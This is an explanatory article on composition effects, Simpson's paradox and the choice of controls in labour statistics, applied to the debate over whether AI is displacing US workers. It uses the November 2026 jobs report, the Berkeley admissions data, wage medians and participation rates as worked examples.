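# Composition effects in statistics on AI's economic impact

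## Two readings of the same figures

A composition effect is a change in an average that comes from a change in the shares of the groups behind it, not from a change within any group. For example, when a population ages, the proportion of adults who work can fall even if the proportion at each age stays the same. The within-group change is what remains when the shares are held fixed. The distinction matters in the debate over AI and work because that debate relies largely on national averages. People who think AI is already weakening workers' position and people who think nothing unusual has happened cite the same unemployment rate, and often the same charts.

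In its jobs report of 4 December 2026, the US Bureau of Labor Statistics estimated that payroll employment fell by 6,000 in November. Economists had expected a gain of 90,000, according to PBS News' *U.S. hiring stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026), and the Bureau also took 78,000 jobs off its earlier figures for September and October. Yet the unemployment rate fell from 4.1% to 4.0%. The participation rate, the share of the population aged 16 and over that is working or looking for work, was 61.9% in the October edition of the Bureau's *The Employment Situation* (2026). It fell to 61.8% in November, according to Xinhua's *U.S. unexpectedly sheds jobs in November* (2026).

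In *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*, Rainey (2026) quotes two economists who disagreed about the same report. Carl Weinberg, chief economist at High Frequency Economics, called it "awesomely strong". He reasoned that nearly everyone who wants a job already has one, so employers can find few people left to hire. Heather Long, chief economist at Navy Federal Credit Union, called it "shockingly weak". She said that few industries were hiring and that inflation had wiped out the average worker's wage gains. Hourly pay had risen 3% over the year, while prices had risen 3.7%. Elise Gould, an economist at the Economic Policy Institute, sided with Long in *A weakening labor market*. She wrote that unemployment had fallen for the "wrong" reasons, because workers had left the labour force.

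This dispute has the same structure as the one over AI, but its elements are easier to explain. AI was only a minor part of it. Rainey mentioned AI once, as a source of investment that had helped manufacturers add 13,000 jobs.

### How the Bureau builds the figures

The unemployment and participation rates come from the household survey, a monthly sample of about 60,000 households. Interviewers sort everyone aged 16 and over into three groups. A person who did any paid work in the survey week is employed. A person with no job who was available for work and had actively searched in the previous four weeks is unemployed. Everyone else is outside the labour force, including those who want a job but have stopped looking.

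The Bureau of Labor Statistics estimated that in October the civilian population aged 16 and over, excluding people in institutions such as prisons and nursing homes, was 275.7 million. Of these, 163.6 million were employed and 7.07 million unemployed, which makes a labour force of 170.7 million. The participation rate is the labour force divided by the population, 170.7 / 275.7, or 61.9%. The unemployment rate is the number of unemployed people divided by the labour force, 7.07 / 170.7, or 4.1%. When an unemployed person stops looking for work, the number of unemployed and the labour force both fall by one, so the unemployment rate goes down.

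In November the labour force shrank by 178,000. The unemployment rate to two decimals was 4.03%, which implies roughly 200,000 fewer unemployed people and almost no change in the number employed. These figures fit Gould's account, in which jobless people gave up looking for work. Because they are net changes, they fit equally well with an account in which 200,000 jobless people found work while nearly as many older workers retired.

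The payroll count comes from a different source, the employer survey, which covers about 119,000 businesses and government agencies with roughly 622,000 worksites. It counts jobs rather than people, so someone with two jobs appears twice, and it leaves out farm workers and most of the self-employed. Because the sample covers about a quarter of all payroll jobs, it is a much better guide to monthly change. Its estimates are still rough. The Bureau first put September's gain at 29,000 jobs, raised it to 60,000 a month later, and then cut it to 3,000.

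The Bureau publishes the smallest change that counts as statistically significant, meaning that sampling error alone would produce a change that large less than one time in ten. The thresholds below are for October and come from the release and the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Labor Force Statistics from the Current Population Survey*.

| Measure | Change in November 2026 | Change needed for significance |
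|---|---|---|
| Jobs on payrolls | −6,000 | about 122,000 |
| Labour force | −178,000 | 673,000 |
| Unemployment rate | −0.11 points | 0.21 points |
| Participation rate | −0.1 points | 0.24 points |

None of the four meets the threshold, so the month's data alone support neither "awesomely strong" nor "shockingly weak". In *BLS Jobs Report Recap (November)*, the economist Guy Berger (2026) told readers to stop rationalising contradictory signals within one report and to look at the last few reports together.

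Averaging reduces the noise but does not end the disagreement. Over three months, payrolls grew by an average of 47,000 a month. Gould described this as "only" 47,000 and saw it as a sign of weakness. Dean Baker, co-founder of the Center for Economic and Policy Research, told Xinhua that the same pace was enough to keep unemployment from rising when net immigration is near zero. They disagree about how many new jobs the country needs, which depends on how fast the labour force is growing. In *What the latest jobs report means for workers in 2027* (Carbonaro, 2026), Bill Adams, chief US economist at Fifth Third Commercial Bank, sided with Baker, pointing to an ageing workforce as well as to immigration.

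It is not even certain whether the labour force grew or shrank. Rainey reported that it had shrunk by a million in a year. But each January the Bureau of Labor Statistics adds new population estimates to the household survey without revising earlier months, so it warns that the January 2026 adjustment affects comparisons with 2025. Berger used an experimental series in which the Bureau does apply the correction to earlier months, and found that the labour force had grown by 337,000.

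### What the sources can show about small groups

If AI hurts some workers before others, the damage will appear first in a narrow group, perhaps people in their early twenties in a handful of occupations. The household survey records age, education and occupation, so it can identify such a group, but the sample will be small. A monthly change of 0.21 points in the overall unemployment rate is statistically significant, while the teenage rate has to change by 2.10 points, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. The teenage rate went from 14.6% in June 2026 to 12.1% in July and back to 14.1% in August, and sampling error could explain much of that movement.

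Sampling error is roughly proportional to one over the square root of a group's size, so it grows as the group gets smaller. By that rule, if a group of one million workers has 6% unemployment, the rate would have to change by about three percentage points in a single month before anyone could rule out chance. Pooling a year of data reduces the margin of error but delays the result.

The employer survey has the larger sample, but it does not record workers' age or occupation. It breaks jobs down by industry, hours and pay. If a software firm replaces its junior programmers with the same number of senior ones, the survey shows no change in employment.

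Private payroll records fill part of that gap. ADP, a company that runs payroll for other firms, holds the ages and job titles of the people it pays. An analysis from Brookings, the Washington research institution, notes that ADP's records are large enough to study narrow age groups, while the household survey's much smaller sample limits such work. But ADP's clients are not a random sample of employers, and researchers who follow only firms that stay with ADP for years miss start-ups and closures. Payrolls also leave out people without jobs. When a 23-year-old disappears from one, researchers can't tell from the payroll record whether she found a better job elsewhere, went back to university or stopped looking for work.

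### Composition cuts both ways

Two gloomy figures circulated after the December report. Half of all unemployed people had been looking for work for 12.2 weeks or more, a five-year high, and 28.0% had been looking for at least 27 weeks, the highest share since December 2021. Berger argued that both were false signals. Unemployment had fallen over the year almost entirely among people out of work for 14 weeks or less, while the number out of work for longer had hardly changed.

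The arithmetic is easy to check. In November 6.9 million people were unemployed, against 7.8 million a year earlier, on the figures in Carbonaro. Twenty-eight per cent of 6.9 million is about 1.9 million. The same 1.9 million would have been 25% of the earlier total. So the long-term share can climb three points without one additional person in long-term unemployment, simply because the others found work or stopped looking. (Which of those they did matters, of course, and Berger's more cheerful conclusion assumes it was mostly the first.)

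Figures that look good overall can mislead in the same way. If a firm pays five people $20 an hour and five people $40, the average is $30. If it then lays off two of the lower-paid workers, average pay rises to $32.50 even though nobody got a raise. The same effect can raise or lower the average hourly earnings in each monthly jobs report, which were $38.00 in October.

Large job losses in a small group can also be hard to see in a national total. If 100,000 of the million workers in an occupation lost their jobs and started looking for work, it would be a disaster for the occupation but would add only 0.06 percentage points to the national unemployment rate, well under the threshold for significance. If they gave up looking for work instead, the rate would barely change.

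### The displacement reading and the continuity reading

The displacement reading holds that AI is already weakening workers' position, even where totals look stable. Its best-known statistical support comes from Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen at Stanford, who used ADP's records and found employment falling among young workers in the occupations most exposed to AI. (An occupation's AI exposure is a score for how much of its work AI can do or is already doing.) The researchers call these workers "canaries in the coal mine", the first to feel a disruption that may reach others. Because the claim is about one group, stable national figures don't refute it.

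Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, goes much further. He thinks half of all white-collar jobs could disappear and unemployment could reach 20%, according to SIEPR's *What is really happening to jobs?* In October's labour force, 20% would be 34 million people, nearly five times the number actually unemployed. People often quote this forecast as if it described the present, but no jobs report from 2026 can confirm or refute it.

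On the continuity reading, the data so far reflect ordinary economic and demographic change, with little or no effect from AI. Neale Mahoney, Erika McEntarfer and Karsen Wahal give a careful version of this reading in a brief from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research (SIEPR). (McEntarfer ran the Bureau of Labor Statistics until August 2025.) They judge AI's effect on total employment "likely small right now". For their main evidence, they sort workers into fifths by AI exposure. Since 2022, the unemployment rate has risen by 0.77 percentage points in the most exposed fifth and 0.85 in the least exposed, which looks like a general softening of the labor market rather than an effect of AI.

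Brookings, by contrast, calls the evidence "inconclusive" and claims of harm to particular groups "premature". This is a judgment about what researchers can know, not an estimate that the effect is small. Exposed occupations differ from others in how much employers over-hired for them during the pandemic and in how well they suit remote work, and either difference could explain a gap. Over the past three years, the mix of occupations has changed about as fast as it did after the arrival of commercial computing in 1984 and the commercial internet in 1996.

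These findings conflict less than their headlines do. A fifth of the labour force is some 34 million people of all ages, so hiring could fall sharply among the youngest of them while the group's unemployment rate barely changed. Mahoney and his co-authors write that AI could be creating pockets of disruption that are hard to see in aggregate data, and that it may be part of the reason why recent graduates are struggling. They also note that human resources executives see AI's effect more in jobs left unfilled, which layoff figures don't count, than in layoffs.

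The exposure comparison still counts against the stronger versions of the displacement reading. If AI were forcing many experienced workers to leave exposed occupations and look for new jobs, unemployment in the most exposed fifth should have risen relative to the rest by now, and it has not.

### Economic disempowerment

Jobs reports track whether people have work, but some writers on AI have a broader worry. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Jan Kulveit and co-authors, January 2025) argues that economies and governments have served people's interests partly because they could not run without people. Firms need workers and customers, and states need taxpayers. If AI does more of the work, that need weakens, and people can gradually lose influence without a sudden takeover or any single decision causing it. Economic disempowerment is the part of this process in which people lose income, bargaining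 power and influence over the economy as it needs their labour less.

Disempowerment can happen without job loss. A translator whose clients now pay her half as much per page to correct machine output has lost income and bargaining power, but the household survey still records her as employed because one hour of paid work is enough. A warehouse worker who is out of work for a month and then finds a job at the same wage has suffered a temporary loss but has not been disempowered. The concept also applies to workers as a group. Everyone could have a job while wages bought a shrinking share of what the economy produces, and firms would then have less reason to care what wage earners want.

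Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, expect less drastic change. In *AI as Normal Technology* (April 2025), they argue that AI will spread through the economy over decades, much as electricity did, because organisations change slowly however fast the technology improves. They also argue that people will remain in control of it. Their best argument is historical. As SIEPR recounts, firms invested heavily in personal computers in the 1980s but saw measurable returns only in the late 1990s, after they had retrained workers and reorganised around the machines. Critics of the analogy reply that firms are adopting AI unusually fast and that it applies to most white-collar work at once.

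The lag makes it hard to use today's totals as evidence. Narayanan and Kapoor would expect national figures to show little disruption four years after the release of ChatGPT, and so would Kulveit and his co-authors, who describe a process that is gradual by definition.

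## Simpson's paradox, changing mixes and the choice of groups

National totals do little to show whether AI is displacing workers or the labor market is continuing much as before, so people on both sides split the totals by age, occupation or education. They dispute which groups to use, though not the arithmetic, and two careful analysts can draw opposite conclusions from the same table because they chose different groups.

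### Shares times rates

An overall rate is a weighted average of the rates in the groups that make up the population. Suppose people over 55 are 40% of adults and half of them work, while 80% of younger adults do. The employment rate is then 0.4 × 50 + 0.6 × 80 = 68%. In general, if s is a group's share of the population and r is its rate, the overall rate R is the sum over all groups:

R = Σ s × r

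If a group's share and rate are s and r in the starting year and s′ and r′ in the end year, its contribution to the total changes by s′r′ − sr. An analyst can divide this change in two obvious ways. She can multiply the change in the rate by the starting share, s(r′ − r), which leaves r′(s′ − s) for the change in the share. Or she can use the end-year share, s′(r′ − r), which leaves r(s′ − s). The two estimates of the rate's effect differ by (s′ − s)(r′ − r), which is zero unless both the share and the rate change.

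In 1955 the demographer Evelyn Kitagawa published a method that divides this piece equally. It amounts to using the average of the two years as weights:

R′ − R = Σ ½(s + s′)(r′ − r) + Σ ½(r + r′)(s′ − s)

This is the shift-share decomposition. The first sum is the within-group change and the second is the composition effect. Together they equal the total change.

Shares add up to 100%, so one group's share can grow only if another's shrinks. The composition effect is positive when the groups whose shares grow have higher rates than those whose shares shrink. *Decomposing demographic change into direct vs. compositional components* (Vaupel and Canudas Romo, 2002) expresses the effect as a covariance between the groups' rates and their growth, and applies it to deaths in the Netherlands. Between 1991 and 1997, the Dutch death rate rose slightly, from 8.63 to 8.70 per thousand people. Falling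 mortality at given ages lowered the rate by 0.075 per thousand a year, but the ageing of the population raised it by 0.087.

A decomposition answers a narrower question than a regression does. The Census Bureau's *Standardization and Decomposition of Rates* gives the example of race and poverty in the United States. Race may strongly predict whether a person is poor, yet changes in the racial mix may explain little of the change in the poverty rate between two years.

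### One invented population

This example groups 1,000 adults by age and by the AI exposure of the occupation they trained for. It uses training rather than current job because the table has to include people without jobs. Each cell gives the number of people and the percentage who have a job.

| Group | Start | Ageing | Cancelling | Reversal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Younger, exposed | 200, 80% | 150, 80% | 200, 71% | 400, 72% |
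| Younger, less exposed | 300, 70% | 250, 70% | 300, 70% | 300, 69% |
| Older, exposed | 200, 60% | 250, 60% | 200, 60% | 200, 59% |
| Older, less exposed | 300, 50% | 350, 50% | 300, 56% | 100, 49% |
| All adults | 64.0% | 62.0% | 64.0% | 66.2% |

In the ageing column, 100 people have moved from the younger groups to the older ones. No group's rate has changed, so the two-point fall in the total is entirely a composition effect. Even if every group's rate had risen by one point, the total would still have fallen, to 63%. People who attribute the low US participation rate of 2026 to ageing are describing this effect.

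In the cancelling column, the groups keep their sizes, but eighteen fewer younger people in exposed occupations have jobs and eighteen more older people in less exposed occupations do, so the total stays at 64%. Both sums in the decomposition are zero, so an analyst has to look at the separate terms inside the first sum, where −1.8 and +1.8 points offset each other. The displacement reading often relies on a pattern like this.

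The reversal column shows Simpson's paradox, in which a trend that holds in every group reverses when the groups are pooled. The rate has fallen by eight points in the younger exposed group and by one point in each of the others. But the total has risen by 2.2 points, because the group with the highest rate has doubled in size while the group with the lowest has shrunk by two thirds. With midpoint weights, the within-group change is −3.1 points and the composition effect is +5.3.

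The within-group change in this column depends on the weights. It is 0.2 × (−8) + 0.8 × (−1) = −2.4 points with starting-year shares and 0.4 × (−8) + 0.6 × (−1) = −3.8 points with end-year shares. The sign can change too. If the other three groups had each gained three points instead of losing one, the within-group change would be +0.8 points with starting-year shares and −1.4 with end-year shares. One analyst could then report an improvement and another a decline without either making a mistake. The midpoint shares give −0.3, which is a conventional way to split the difference. When the choice of year changes the sign, a careful analyst reports both results.

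According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simpson's Paradox* (2021), Karl Pearson described the phenomenon in 1899 and Udny Yule in 1903, half a century before the 1951 paper by Edward Simpson that gave it its name. A reversal can occur only if the groups have different rates and the mix of groups differs between the two sides of the comparison. An overall rate always lies between the lowest and highest group rates, so if every group's rate in one year is higher than every group's rate in the other, no change of mix can reverse the ranking.

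Such reversals occur in real data. Early in the Covid-19 pandemic, the overall case fatality rate was higher in Italy than in China, but the rate within every age group was higher in China. This happened because the people with confirmed cases in Italy were older.

### Three other errors

The ecological fallacy is the mistake of drawing conclusions about individuals from averages for places or groups. Suppose that in city A, 80% of adults who trained for exposed occupations have jobs, compared with 90% of other adults, while in city B the rates are 60% and 70%. Exposed workers do worse in both cities. But if 70% of adults in city A trained for exposed occupations and only 30% in city B did, the overall employment rates are 83% in city A and 67% in city B. Someone who saw only these averages could wrongly conclude that exposed workers are more likely to have jobs. This differs from Simpson's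 paradox because exposed workers still do worse when the two cities are pooled.

Selection bias arises when a dataset leaves out people for a reason related to the outcome. A survey of working translators may show steady fees per page because those with the worst offers have quit. Fixed weights can correct for a change in mix when the data include every group, but they can't correct for the translators who quit, because the survey has no data on them.

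Reclassifying a worker can raise the average wage of both the group they leave and the group they join. Suppose three workers in exposed occupations earn $30, $50 and $70 an hour, an average of $50, and two in other occupations earn $10 and $20, an average of $15. If a researcher revises the exposure scores and the $30 worker moves to the less exposed group, the averages rise to $60 and $20. Nobody's pay has changed, and the average of all five is still $36. Statisticians call this the Will Rogers phenomenon, after the American comedian's joke about migrants who raised the average intelligence of both the state they left and the one they moved to. The effect also works in reverse, and may explain part of a well-known result about American wages.

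### Berkeley admissions, 1973

In the autumn of 1973, 12,763 people applied for graduate study at the University of California, Berkeley. The university admitted 44% of the 8,442 men and 35% of the 4,321 women, according to Bhadane, Mooij and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data*. Peter Bickel, Eugene Hammel and William O'Connell investigated whether Berkeley was discriminating against women, and reported in 1975 that the gap vanished when they compared men and women within departments. The table below gives the figures for the six largest departments, which received over a third of the applications. They come from the University of Pennsylvania's *Sex Bias in Graduate Admissions?*

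| Department | Men applying | Women applying | Men admitted | Women admitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 825 | 108 | 62% | 82% |
| B | 560 | 25 | 63% | 68% |
| C | 325 | 593 | 37% | 34% |
| D | 417 | 375 | 33% | 35% |
| E | 191 | 393 | 28% | 24% |
| F | 373 | 341 | 6% | 7% |
| All six | 2,691 | 1,835 | 45% | 30% |

More than half of the men but only 7% of the women applied to department A or B, both of which admitted most of their applicants. If men and women had each applied to the six departments in the same proportions as all applicants combined, the admission rates would have been 39% for men and 43% for women, according to the University of Pennsylvania page.

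The shift-share formula works for a gap between two groups of people just as it does for a gap between two years. The exact counts in the University of Toronto's *Berkeley Graduate Admissions Data* put the gap at 14.2 points in men's favour. Differences in where people applied contribute +17.7 points and differences in admission rates within departments contribute −3.5. Nearly all of the −3.5 comes from department A, and the other five roughly cancel out. (Strictly speaking, then, this famous example is not a full Simpson's paradox, because departments C and E admitted a larger share of men.)

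Bickel and his co-authors found no pattern of discrimination by admissions committees, but they wrote, in a passage that *Causal Reasoning for Algorithmic Fairness* (2018) quotes, that women were "shunted by their socialisation and education" toward more crowded and less well-funded fields. The composition effect of 17.7 points is a clue to where a disadvantage arose, and it would be a mistake to subtract it and call the remainder the true effect of being a woman.

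The statistician William Kruskal also objected that an unrecorded factor, such as the applicant's state of residence, might influence both the choice of department and the chance of admission. If the women who applied to a department were unusually well prepared, for instance, equal admission rates would mean that the department had held them to a higher standard.

Bhadane and colleagues allow for such hidden factors and ask whether the data could still prove discrimination. For each department, they calculate the share of all male applicants who applied there and were admitted, calculate the same share for women, and keep the larger. They do the same for applicants who were rejected there. If the two figures add up to more than 1, sex must have affected admission directly. The sum did not exceed 1 in any of the six departments, and they concluded that fairness is "undecidable" from these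 data.

But the test could not have detected discrimination here. The sum for a department can never exceed the share of all male applicants who applied there plus the share of all female applicants who did. That total is highest for department C, where it is only 0.44. The data would have passed even if all six departments had rejected every woman. If hidden causes are allowed, an admissions table of this kind can neither establish discrimination nor rule it out.

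### American pay after 2000 and in 2020

*The most misleading statistics of all, thanks to Simpson's Paradox* (Hern, 2013) describes a puzzle that Floyd Norris of the New York Times noticed. From 2000 to 2013 the median weekly wage in the United States rose by 0.9% after inflation. But the median fell by 7.9% for high-school dropouts, 4.7% for high-school graduates, 7.6% for people with some college education and 1.2% for people with a degree.

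The overall median rose because degree holders, who earn the most, became a larger share of workers. The economics blog Cafe Hayek (2013) reports that the number of women aged 25 and over who worked full time and had at least a bachelor's degree rose from 11.6 million in 2000 to 17.2 million in 2012.

The reason the group medians fell is less clear. Employers may have been paying less for the same worker, or the cause may have been the Will Rogers phenomenon in reverse. Suppose a young woman who would have been among the best-paid high-school graduates goes to college instead and becomes one of the lower-paid degree holders. Typical pay falls in both groups, though nobody earns less than before. We can't tell the two explanations apart from education figures alone.

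Downey, in *Simpson’s paradox and real wages*, extended the comparison to 2019, with more mixed results. Real wages were about 5% lower than in 2000 for people with some college and also lower for those with a high-school diploma or a bachelor's degree. They were about the same for people with advanced degrees and slightly higher for dropouts. The gain for dropouts surprised him, and he suspected selection. The figures cover only full-time workers, so the median rises if the lowest paid lose their jobs or move to part-time work.

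The jump in pay in 2020 is easier to interpret because Erin Crust, Mary Daly and Bart Hobijn could follow the same people in their Economic Letter for the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco (2020). In the second quarter of 2020, median weekly earnings of full-time workers were 10.4% higher than a year before. For people who had worked full time throughout the year, growth was almost eight percentage points lower. Since the end of 2019, growth in the published median had risen by 6.4 percentage points, while growth for these continuously employed workers had fallen by 2.4 points. About half of those who went from full-time work to joblessness came from the lowest-paid quarter of workers, so their departure raised the median.

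Cruder corrections captured only part of this effect. The Atlanta Fed (2021) looked at average pay in private production and nonsupervisory jobs, where growth jumped by 4.5 percentage points between February and April 2020. Removing leisure and hospitality, a low-paid sector with heavy layoffs, reduces that jump by only 1.9 points. When employers rehire low-paid workers, the distortion reverses and measured pay growth understates the recovery.

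If AI led firms to hire fewer juniors, average pay would rise in the same way. Analysts could easily mistake rising pay in exposed occupations for a sign of higher demand for workers there.

### Confounders and mediators

The right correction was fairly obvious in 2020 but not at Berkeley. Comparing applicants within each department tests whether committees treated men and women alike, but it leaves out whatever steered women to crowded fields. The computer scientist Judea Pearl offers a general rule for choosing which variables to hold fixed in *Understanding Simpson's Paradox* (2013).

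1. A table records which things occurred together. Different causal processes can produce exactly the same table, so no calculation on its numbers can reveal which process was at work.
2. If an action makes an outcome more likely in every group, it must make it more likely in the whole population, provided that the action doesn't change the relative sizes of the groups. Pearl calls this the "sure-thing" theorem.
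3. Suppose, then, that the action has no influence on who is in which group. If the pooled figures contradict the group figures, the people who got the treatment must have differed from the rest to begin with. The grouping variable is a confounder, a factor that influences both the treatment and the outcome. The analyst should hold it fixed and trust the group figures.
4. Suppose instead that the action moves people from one group to another. The proviso in the theorem fails. The grouping variable is now a mediator, a factor through which the action has its effect, and holding it fixed removes that part of the effect. The analyst should trust the total.
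5. Whether the action moves people between groups is a fact about the world that isn't in the table. It has to come from outside knowledge, or from an assumption.

Pearl illustrates this with 80 patients, half of whom take a drug.

| | Recovered with the drug | Recovered without it |
|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 18 of 30 (60%) | 7 of 10 (70%) |
| Group 2 | 2 of 10 (20%) | 9 of 30 (30%) |
| Everyone | 20 of 40 (50%) | 16 of 40 (40%) |

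Let Group 1 be men and Group 2 women. The drug can't change a patient's sex. Men recover more often than women with or without the drug, and more of them took it, so the bottom row makes the drug look better than it is. With the mix held fixed at half men and half women, the recovery rate is 40% with the drug and 50% without it, so doctors shouldn't prescribe it.

Now suppose the numbers in the table stay the same, but Group 1 is patients with low blood pressure after treatment and Group 2 is those with high blood pressure. The drug works by lowering blood pressure, and 30 of the 40 people who took it ended up in Group 1, compared with 10 of the others. Comparing patients within each group would leave out this benefit and capture only the drug's side effects. The bottom row therefore gives the right answer, and doctors should prescribe the drug.

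The same example applies to AI if the drug becomes an employer's adoption of AI and recovery becomes still having a job two years later. If Group 1 is people who already had a degree when the employer adopted AI, adoption caused job losses, because it lowered the chance of keeping a job by ten percentage points for both graduates and non-graduates. But adoption saved jobs if Group 1 is people in supervisory posts two years later and adoption moved many of them into those posts.

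Both verdicts assume that nothing else differs between adopters and other employers, which is a strong assumption in practice. To account for other differences, the analyst can use the back-door criterion, Pearl's formal version of the rule. The analyst draws all the causal paths between treatment and outcome, then chooses variables to hold fixed. None of these variables may be a consequence of the treatment, and together they must block every path that connects the treatment to the outcome through a cause of the treatment.

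Some variables recorded before the treatment bias the estimate when an analyst holds them fixed, because they are common effects of two separate causes. Checking which variable came first is therefore not enough. Pearl illustrates this with two coin tosses. The tosses are independent, but once we know that at least one coin landed tails, the result of one helps predict the other.

When a variable is a mediator, the within-group comparison can still be useful as an estimate of the direct effect, the part that doesn't run through the mediator. Bickel and his co-authors wanted to estimate the direct effect of sex on committees' decisions at Berkeley. But direct and indirect effects don't always add up to the total effect. *Simpson's paradox in Covid-19 case fatality rates* (2020) gives the example of a drug that activates a protein and then attacks the disease jointly with it. Neither the drug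 nor the activated protein works alone, so the direct and indirect effects are both zero, even though taking the drug helps the patient.

### Age, occupation and labour force status

In data on the whole population, age is usually a confounder worth holding fixed, because it influences both what work people do and whether they work at all, and AI doesn't change anyone's date of birth. It may not be a confounder in payroll data, because AI can change who is on the payroll. If firms respond to AI by no longer hiring 22-year-olds, their workforces grow older, and an analyst who holds the age mix of employees fixed removes the change she is trying to measure.

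Occupation can be a confounder or a result of AI, depending on when researchers record it. A worker's occupation before AI arrived, say in early 2022, is a confounder because it influenced both how exposed she would be and how she would have fared anyway. For example, employers over-hired for some jobs during the pandemic and would have cut back with or without AI. A worker's occupation in 2026, however, may be a result of AI. If a translator loses her clients and takes a job in a shop, a comparison by current occupation counts her as an employed shop assistant, and the average for translators covers only those who are still translators. Sorting people by their earlier occupation fixes this for experienced workers but not for new entrants, who had no earlier occupation and are the group that most interests people who hold the displacement reading.

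Education can also be read as either a confounder or a mediator, and researchers who study entry-level hiring disagree about whether to control for it. In principle, a variable can be both at once. *Causal Confirmation Measures* (2023) includes cases in which the estimated effect depends on whether a third variable is treated as a confounder or a mediator.

Labour force status is the riskiest of the three, because analysts hold it fixed, often without noticing, whenever they compare unemployment rates. Suppose that of 100 people in exposed occupations, 90 have jobs, 2 are looking for one and 8 have given up looking. Of 100 people in less exposed occupations, 94 have jobs, 4 are looking and 2 have given up. The unemployment rate is 2.2% in the exposed group and 4.1% in the other, so exposed workers seem better off even though fewer of them have jobs.

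This weakens one of the better arguments for the continuity reading, SIEPR's finding that unemployment has risen about as much among the least exposed workers as among the most exposed. The finding doesn't rule out that exposed workers have been leaving the labour force at a higher rate. To test that, researchers would need to track people after they leave their occupations, including those who stop working.

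Status can also act like the revealed coin toss. A jobless person is more likely to keep looking for work if her prospects are good or if she has no savings. Exposed workers who are still looking may therefore be disproportionately people who can't afford to stop and who take the first job on offer. Their short spells of unemployment would suggest strong demand for their skills but would actually be due to financial need.

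Choosing the wrong controls can lead an analyst to overstate or understate AI's effects. An analyst who controls for too little will blame AI for the end of the pandemic hiring boom. Adding too many controls will lead the analyst to attribute AI's effects to changes in occupation, participation or the age of the workforce, even though each adjustment will look like good statistical practice.

### Searching through subgroups

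An analyst determined to find harm, or to find none, can keep splitting the data until the figures support that conclusion. Pearl concedes that adding factors to an analysis can reverse any statistical relationship. In his example, students who smoke get higher grades overall, lower grades within each age group, and higher grades again within each combination of age and parental income. He also describes a causal structure with five background variables in which the association changes sign each time an analyst adds the next one.

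The difficulty also arises when an unobserved common cause lies behind the association. *Resolution of Simpson's paradox via the common cause principle* (2024) finds that if this cause can take three or more values, either the pooled ranking or the group ranking could be the answer, depending on what the cause is.

When American workers are split by education, typical wages fell in every group after 2000 while the overall median rose. A split by race and sex for 1980 to 2005 shows the opposite pattern, with every group gaining more than the overall median. In figures by the author Edward Conard that the New Statesman reproduced, median income for all workers rose by only 3% after inflation, from $25,000 to $25,700, but by 15% for white men, 16% for nonwhite men, 75% for white women and 62% for nonwhite women. Women and nonwhite workers earned less and had become a larger part of the workforce.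 The Big Questions' *The Numbers Racket* (2012) recalculates the 1980 median as if the workforce had already had its later mix, which lowers it to $19,600 and raises the gain from 3% to 31%.

The two splits cover different periods, so they don't contradict each other, but a writer could choose the first to show decline or the second to show progress. Grouping also changes the trend, on a smaller scale, for men aged 25 to 44. Brookings found that their median earnings fell from $34,000 to $33,000 between 1982 and 2013, while earnings were flat for Hispanic men and rose for white men, black men and others.

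Chance makes the problem worse. If an analyst divides the household survey into five age bands, ten occupational groups, four levels of education and two sexes, there are 400 cells. At the 10 percent significance level used by the Bureau of Labor Statistics, about 40 cells would show statistically significant changes in a month when nothing had really changed. About 20 of those would be declines, any of which could be the basis for an alarming article.

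The best-known remedy is to name the groups before looking at the outcome. If a researcher commits in advance to studying people aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed fifth of occupations, a decline among them is strong evidence, unlike the same decline picked out of 400 cells. But labour market data come out monthly, so few people who write about them can choose groups without having seen earlier results. It is more practical to treat a decline found by searching as a hypothesis and test it on later data or in another country.

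Announcing fixed weights in advance, such as the age mix of 2022, prevents an analyst from choosing a more convenient year afterwards. The Bureau's Employment Cost Index similarly tracks wages for a fixed set of jobs, and in 2020 it pointed to a slowdown while the headline measures were rising sharply. But fixed weights can't capture a change in the mix itself. If firms stopped hiring junior analysts but kept pay for those jobs the same, an index of pay in a fixed set of jobs could show no decline.

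Finer groups also make estimates less reliable. *Judicious Judgment Meets Unsettling Updating* (2017) describes a trade-off between relevance and robustness. A narrow group resembles the person or problem at issue more closely but contains fewer people. That gives analysts a reason to stop splitting well before 400 cells.

In simulations that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites, no more than about 3% of randomly generated tables showed a full reversal. This suggests that reversals are hard to find without searching for them, so the claim that splitting data can produce almost any story is too strong. But analysts don't choose their splits at random, so the figure doesn't show that any particular analyst didn't search for a reversal.

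A change of mix can move the total by no more than the share of people who changed groups multiplied by the widest gap between group rates. If one adult in a hundred has moved between groups whose employment rates differ by at most 30 points, the mix can account for at most 0.3 points of any change in total employment. With the same gap, someone who attributes a two-point fall to the mix would have to show that at least one adult in fifteen had moved.

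## Labour force participation in an ageing population

The US participation rate barely moved for almost three years, then fell from 62.4% in December 2025 to 61.4% in July 2026. Axios' *Aging U.S. demographics jolt labor market data* reports that, outside the pandemic, the rate had not been so low since 1976. Gioino (2026), in *Labor force participation falls to 61.5%*, reported that 720,000 people left the labour force in June alone. The rate had recovered to 61.8% by November.

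Some commentators concluded that jobseekers were giving up, and a few saw a connection with AI. The investment firm PIMCO considered AI a plausible cause because hiring had weakened most among younger and highly educated workers, the group most exposed to AI. In Marketplace's *Why are so many men opting out of the labor force?* (2026), Remy Levin, an economist at the University of Connecticut, suggested that young men who read online that there will be no jobs may see no point in looking for one, so new technology could keep them out of the labour force even without taking any of their jobs. Axios' *Fewer and fewer older Americans are working* (2026) cited a Wall Street Journal report that some older workers were retiring rather than adapt to AI, but described such departures as minor compared with population ageing.

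### Population controls

A large part of the fall came from a change in the weights that the Bureau of Labor Statistics uses in its household survey. Each person in the sample represents a few thousand others. The Census Bureau sets the weights so that the survey's totals match its separate estimates, called population controls, of the number of people of each age, sex, race and Hispanic ethnicity. If the Census Bureau raises its estimate of the number of women over 65 by 5%, the answers of those in the sample count for about 5% more. Few of them work, so the participation rate falls even though nobody has left a job.

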